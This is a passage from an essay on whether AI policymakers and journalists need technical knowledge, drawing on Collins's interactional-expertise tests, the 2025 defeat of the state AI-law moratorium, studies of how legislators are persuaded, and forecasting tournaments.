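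This is better evidence than a journalist's account of what works, but it doesn't show that technical study caused the difference. There were only eight specialists, and editors may give the health beat to people who were already good reporters. Several of the criteria also measure general journalistic care more than medical knowledge. The outlet mattered too. The unadjusted gap between the best and worst outlets was 26 points, compared with 15.5 between the best and worst groups of authors. A reporter covering AI might therefore gain as much from a demanding editor as from a machine learning course.

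The other health journalists had most of the specialists' advantage over general reporters. This fits Brundage's expectation of diminishing returns, though the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap.

### How much is enough?

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, distinguishes two kinds of expertise in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently and make sound technical judgements about it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for a long time. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) lists specialist journalists among the people who rely on it.

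Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, but he could not do their calculations or build their instruments. A physicist in the field emailed seven technical, non-mathematical questions to him and to another physicist. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two mistook his answers for the physicist's.

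In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test, which he reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2017). Several groups answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32, without seeing who had written it. The informed social scientists in the table knew his work on gravitational waves.

| Who answered | Score from physicists in the field | Score from informed social scientists | Score from other social scientists |
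|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in the field | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The physicists in the field rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The markers with no background gave everyone about the same score, which suggests that an editor who knows nothing about AI may be unable to tell a well-informed reporter from a merely fluent one. General physics training didn't help people much with their answers. The physicists from nearby fields averaged 2.4 points per answer, on a scale where 2 meant "unconvincing". The best of them had relied on seminars, committee papers and articles at the level of *Scientific American*, much as a conscientious AI reporter might.

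These samples are tiny. One outsider took the tests, three physicists represented each kind of physics, and only two people without a background marked the answers. But Collins and his colleagues have found the same pattern elsewhere. Blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, did better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind (86% against 13%).

Collins is also a demanding example to follow. He first interviewed these physicists in 1972, and he went to most of their conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s. He came to like them and their project, which would be a risk for a journalist who is supposed to keep some distance.

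His knowledge also faded once he saw less of them. In the second test, he thought the physicists had got a question about underground detectors wrong. He believed the main benefit of building underground was avoiding small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. AI reporters can fall behind in the same way, as happened with the explainer on California's compute threshold, and probably faster.

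Patel and most reporters don't need to pass for researchers. Patel's standard is to be able to draw insights from a leading expert that he doesn't have himself, which he can usually do after a week or two of preparation. A reporter who wants to ask about a token budget probably needs only an hour of reading. Judging which of two researchers is right about RL takes much more, and Collins's results suggest that popular articles and occasional talks aren't enough.

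It is less clear whether someone has to build anything. Collins reached his level by conversation alone, while Patel learns most from writing code. Programming may be a useful shortcut for people who can't spend ten years at conferences, but neither man's experience tests that. Patel has since moved a little closer to contributory expertise by working on a study with a Princeton student. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports the study's finding that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. He estimates the computing bill at tens of thousands of dollars to $100,000.

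Collins found that he could repair most gaps in his technical knowledge with a short conversation or a few emails. Keeping track of whom to take seriously was much harder. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. By 2015 Collins could no longer judge the credibility of many of the people involved. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived that September, he saved emails from 45 people over two days and knew only about 20 of them. A reporter new to AI can look up what a token is, but has to ask several researchers, preferably at rival labs, which papers they ignore.

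## Does political skill matter more than technical knowledge?

A staffer can know how to count training compute and still have no effect on a law if legislators won't meet with them. 80,000 Hours treats political and technical skill as equally important in policy jobs. Some people who lobby for AI safety go further and say political work is what the field lacks most.

### The case for advocacy

In 2025 the head of a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws put the argument as a formula. The expected value of work on AI governance is roughly

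V = Q × P,

where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing. On this view, a good engineering technique spreads by itself because developers want reliable products, but a law has opponents and must compete for attention. A congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal.

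The same lobbyist counted about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance in the US and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count relies on job titles from public web pages, and the list behind it is unpublished. It also leaves out the ten people at the lobbyist's own organisation, who would lower the ratio to about 3.1 if they were all advocates.

V is the product of Q and P, so raising either by 10% raises V by 10%, and the better one to work on depends on which is easier to raise. Suppose Q grows in proportion to Rᵃ and P in proportion to Aᵇ, where R and A are the numbers of researchers and advocates. Moving one person from research to advocacy then changes the logarithm of V by about b/A − a/R, so for a fixed total staff the best ratio is R/A = a/b. If a and b are both 1, the best split is even, and moving 73 people from research to advocacy would raise V by 48%. If a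 is three times b, the existing ratio is about right. Nobody has measured a or b. If a bill would do harm, Q is negative and stronger advocacy makes things worse.

The formula compares policy researchers with lobbyists, and people in either job may or may not know how developers train a model. The estimate of one hour per proposal is a reason to learn the basics, because a staffer who already knows them can spend that hour on the proposal instead of on the jargon.

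In a mid-2026 essay, the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers argued that political will is the bottleneck, because companies and governments already neglect measures they know about. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 35%. A company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would score 59%. Closing the gap between those scores takes willingness more than research, though no company's current practices would supply the other 41 points. The writer acknowledges an interest, since the think tank does the kind of work the essay recommends. The writer also complains that some officials in charge of AI do not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Persuading those officials will involve teaching them some technical details.

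A college student who had talked to congressional staffers made the related claim on LessWrong that a good argument is necessary in Washington, but lawmakers mostly go by who is making it and whether they trust that person. The student admits to not being an expert, but there is experimental evidence that status affects access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who were campaign donors, and told a random selection of the offices that the members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available considerably more often when their offices had been told. The experiment measured who got a meeting and did not test what persuades policymakers during one.

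### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The proposal is a good test of these claims because it failed despite support from the White House and the largest companies. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies.

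Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants so it could go into a budget bill. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), because opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

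On Sunday 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic, agreed on a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed child safety laws and laws protecting artists' voices and likenesses as exempt. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), her main concerns were Tennessee's AI laws and children's online safety, for which she had long campaigned.

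At 9:55 that evening, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the new text (Arnold and Bullock, *The AI Moratorium*, 2025). The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A comma separated this phrase from the list of exempt laws, which suggested that the condition applied to the whole list and not only to its last item, common law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists, would probably fail the condition because it falls almost entirely on AI companies, and companies could at least challenge it in court. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* instead described the compromise as simply naming more kinds of law that would be exempt.

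By Monday a coalition of more than 130 organisations was making the same argument about the burden clause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Democrats quoted both the coalition and the lawyers. Cruz would not remove the phrase, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99–1 to strip out the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost. According to the LessWrong post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, even the one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle.

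Accounts differ on what changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, credits the coalition's letter about the burden clause. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told The Verge that the podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis were entirely responsible. Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that the deciding factor was Republican hostility to large technology companies (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). These explanations overlap, since Bannon and Davis were also warning their audience about a loophole. The legal analysis probably mattered, because Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought her laws were safe and left it when she was told they weren't. It's impossible to say whether the analysis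 would have been enough without the phone calls.

Machine learning plays no role in any of these accounts. Arnold and Bullock had to know that the ELVIS Act is aimed at AI imitations of artists, but not how a model produces one. They needed skill at reading statutes, and the two commentaries they had already published on the moratorium must have helped them respond so fast. The case is good evidence for the value of having expertise ready on the night it is needed, and allies who know which senator to send it to.

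The moratorium's defeat is weaker evidence about writing laws. Amba Kak, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, says that it is easy to agree on what we don't want and harder to say what we do want. Opponents of the moratorium could object to it for different reasons, but anyone drafting a federal standard would have to decide which models it covers, possibly with a compute threshold. That task has since come closer. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts that a second attempt in Congress to override state laws also failed, but that in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would override them.

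The victory also came from an alliance that may not last. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* guesses that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed, because Blackburn was ready to compromise once she thought children and artists were protected. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises AI safety groups to look for policies that also genuinely serve other political goals, and to have proposals ready for when interest rises (Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*). Following this advice takes political judgement, but someone must first work out whether the proposals would reduce the risk.

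### Stories and expert information

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment that compared stories with neutral facts as ways of getting US state legislators' attention. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 legislative offices, each randomly assigned one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

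*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports in its abstract that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the control message, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to stories.

Random assignment across so many offices makes this better evidence than a lobbyist's recollections. It shows that an advocate doesn't have to choose facts over stories to get a legislator's office to click on a link. But it doesn't show that stories work better than facts, or that an office that clicks will support a bill. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. The Schiffs also didn't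 vary how much the sender knew about AI, and someone had to know enough to choose a true story and explain what had gone wrong in it.

Other experiments tested whether information changes legislators' views, not just whether it gets their attention. To see if it changed their positions on bills, the political scientist Adam Zelizer met about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefed each on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16. His optimistic conclusion is the title of his account for the Niskanen Center, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about what proposals would cost, but that expert research made those beliefs more accurate. In four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, a non-partisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate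 or a professional lobbyist did. None of these studies was about AI, but they suggest that a trusted insider who knows the subject can be more persuasive than someone with only one of those advantages.

### Specialists and skilled generalists

If political skill can partly replace technical knowledge in getting a hearing, perhaps good general judgement can replace it in deciding what to believe. Some evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biology. Some were specialists in these fields and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

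By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the two groups had been almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But the specialists did better on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

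| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they also thought each one unlikely. A policy adviser who relied on either group would have prepared for slower progress than occurred. There were also only four questions, and all four resolved in favor of faster progress, so anyone who was more optimistic about AI would have scored better, with or without technical knowledge.

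The comparison is even less informative about the risks that many AI policies are meant to reduce. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a minister can't use it to decide whose warnings to believe. But taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, far more than the difference between the groups. Asking several people may therefore help more than searching for the best one, although simply extending past trends did about as well.

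### Can a generalist leave it to specialists?

The moratorium fight is a good example of division of labour. Blackburn's office didn't have to do its own analysis of a comma, because outside lawyers did one overnight. A legislator with good contacts can also get outside help with a question about reinforcement learning or chips.

Asking an AI model costs even less than asking a human specialist. If someone gave a current model the October 2022 chip rule and asked how Nvidia might get round it, the answer would probably include the fact that the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions. This weakens the case for memorising technical details. But the companies that build the leading models also lobby on these rules, and no model can reliably supply a figure that a rival company keeps secret. The user also has to think of asking, and to notice when an answer is vague.

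A harder problem is choosing between advisers who disagree. A Vox journalist described two well-informed people who had reached reasonable but contradictory conclusions about the pace of AI progress, and asked how someone who knew less was supposed to tell which was right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament had four months to discuss their views and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much. A few weeks of study is unlikely to let an official settle a disagreement that those forecasters could not. An official who knows nothing about a field may not even recognise who is well informed, like the markers in Collins's test who had no background in the subject.

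The advice that reaches officials is also lopsided. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. A meeting does not guarantee influence, and an official drafting the AI Act had good reason to talk to the companies it would regulate. But an official who relies on whoever asks for a meeting will hear mostly from industry.

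Blackburn's dispute with Cruz shows that a generalist can sometimes get by without judging the technical argument. If the burden clause did not threaten her laws, Cruz could have reassured her by removing it. His refusal was some evidence that it did, though he may have wanted the clause for other laws. An official can likewise ask a company to put a claimed exemption into the text, or to publish the number it says is harmless, and learn from the response. This works best when the official knows which number to ask for.

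### Learning from people in the industry

Officials may also trust technical people too much, as Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, argued in 2023 (*The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*). By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He also notes that Britain's government moved closer to the technologists' view of AI risk after Rishi Sunak met the heads of the leading companies. The timing fits his argument but doesn't prove that the meeting caused the change.

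Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan shared computing resources for researchers. The law required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run such a resource, but included only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was supposed to solve, which was that the cost of computing might keep new competitors out of AI. Whether it does is a question for economists, and Mittelsteadt thinks the task force got the answer wrong.

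The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that the US government had been persuaded to let industry-centred expertise lead its approach to AI, yet much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, a narrow bill on the largest developers. Companies that willingly teach officials about AI can still oppose the rules those officials write.

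This complicates the advice to learn the technical details, because Collins learned through long conversations with specialists, and many AI specialists work for companies with a stake in policy. A staffer who spends two years talking to researchers at one lab may come to like them, as Collins did his physicists, and adopt their view of which risks are serious without noticing. No study measures how often this happens in AI policy. Reading code, running a small model, or talking to the company's rivals and critics carries less of this risk than relying on one company's explanations.

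Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop reserving leadership posts for technical experts, but he also wants agencies to train more of their non-technical staff in technology. He cites a scheme the US State Department was testing, which assigns diplomats to study a technology for several years and gives them credit for it on their employment records.
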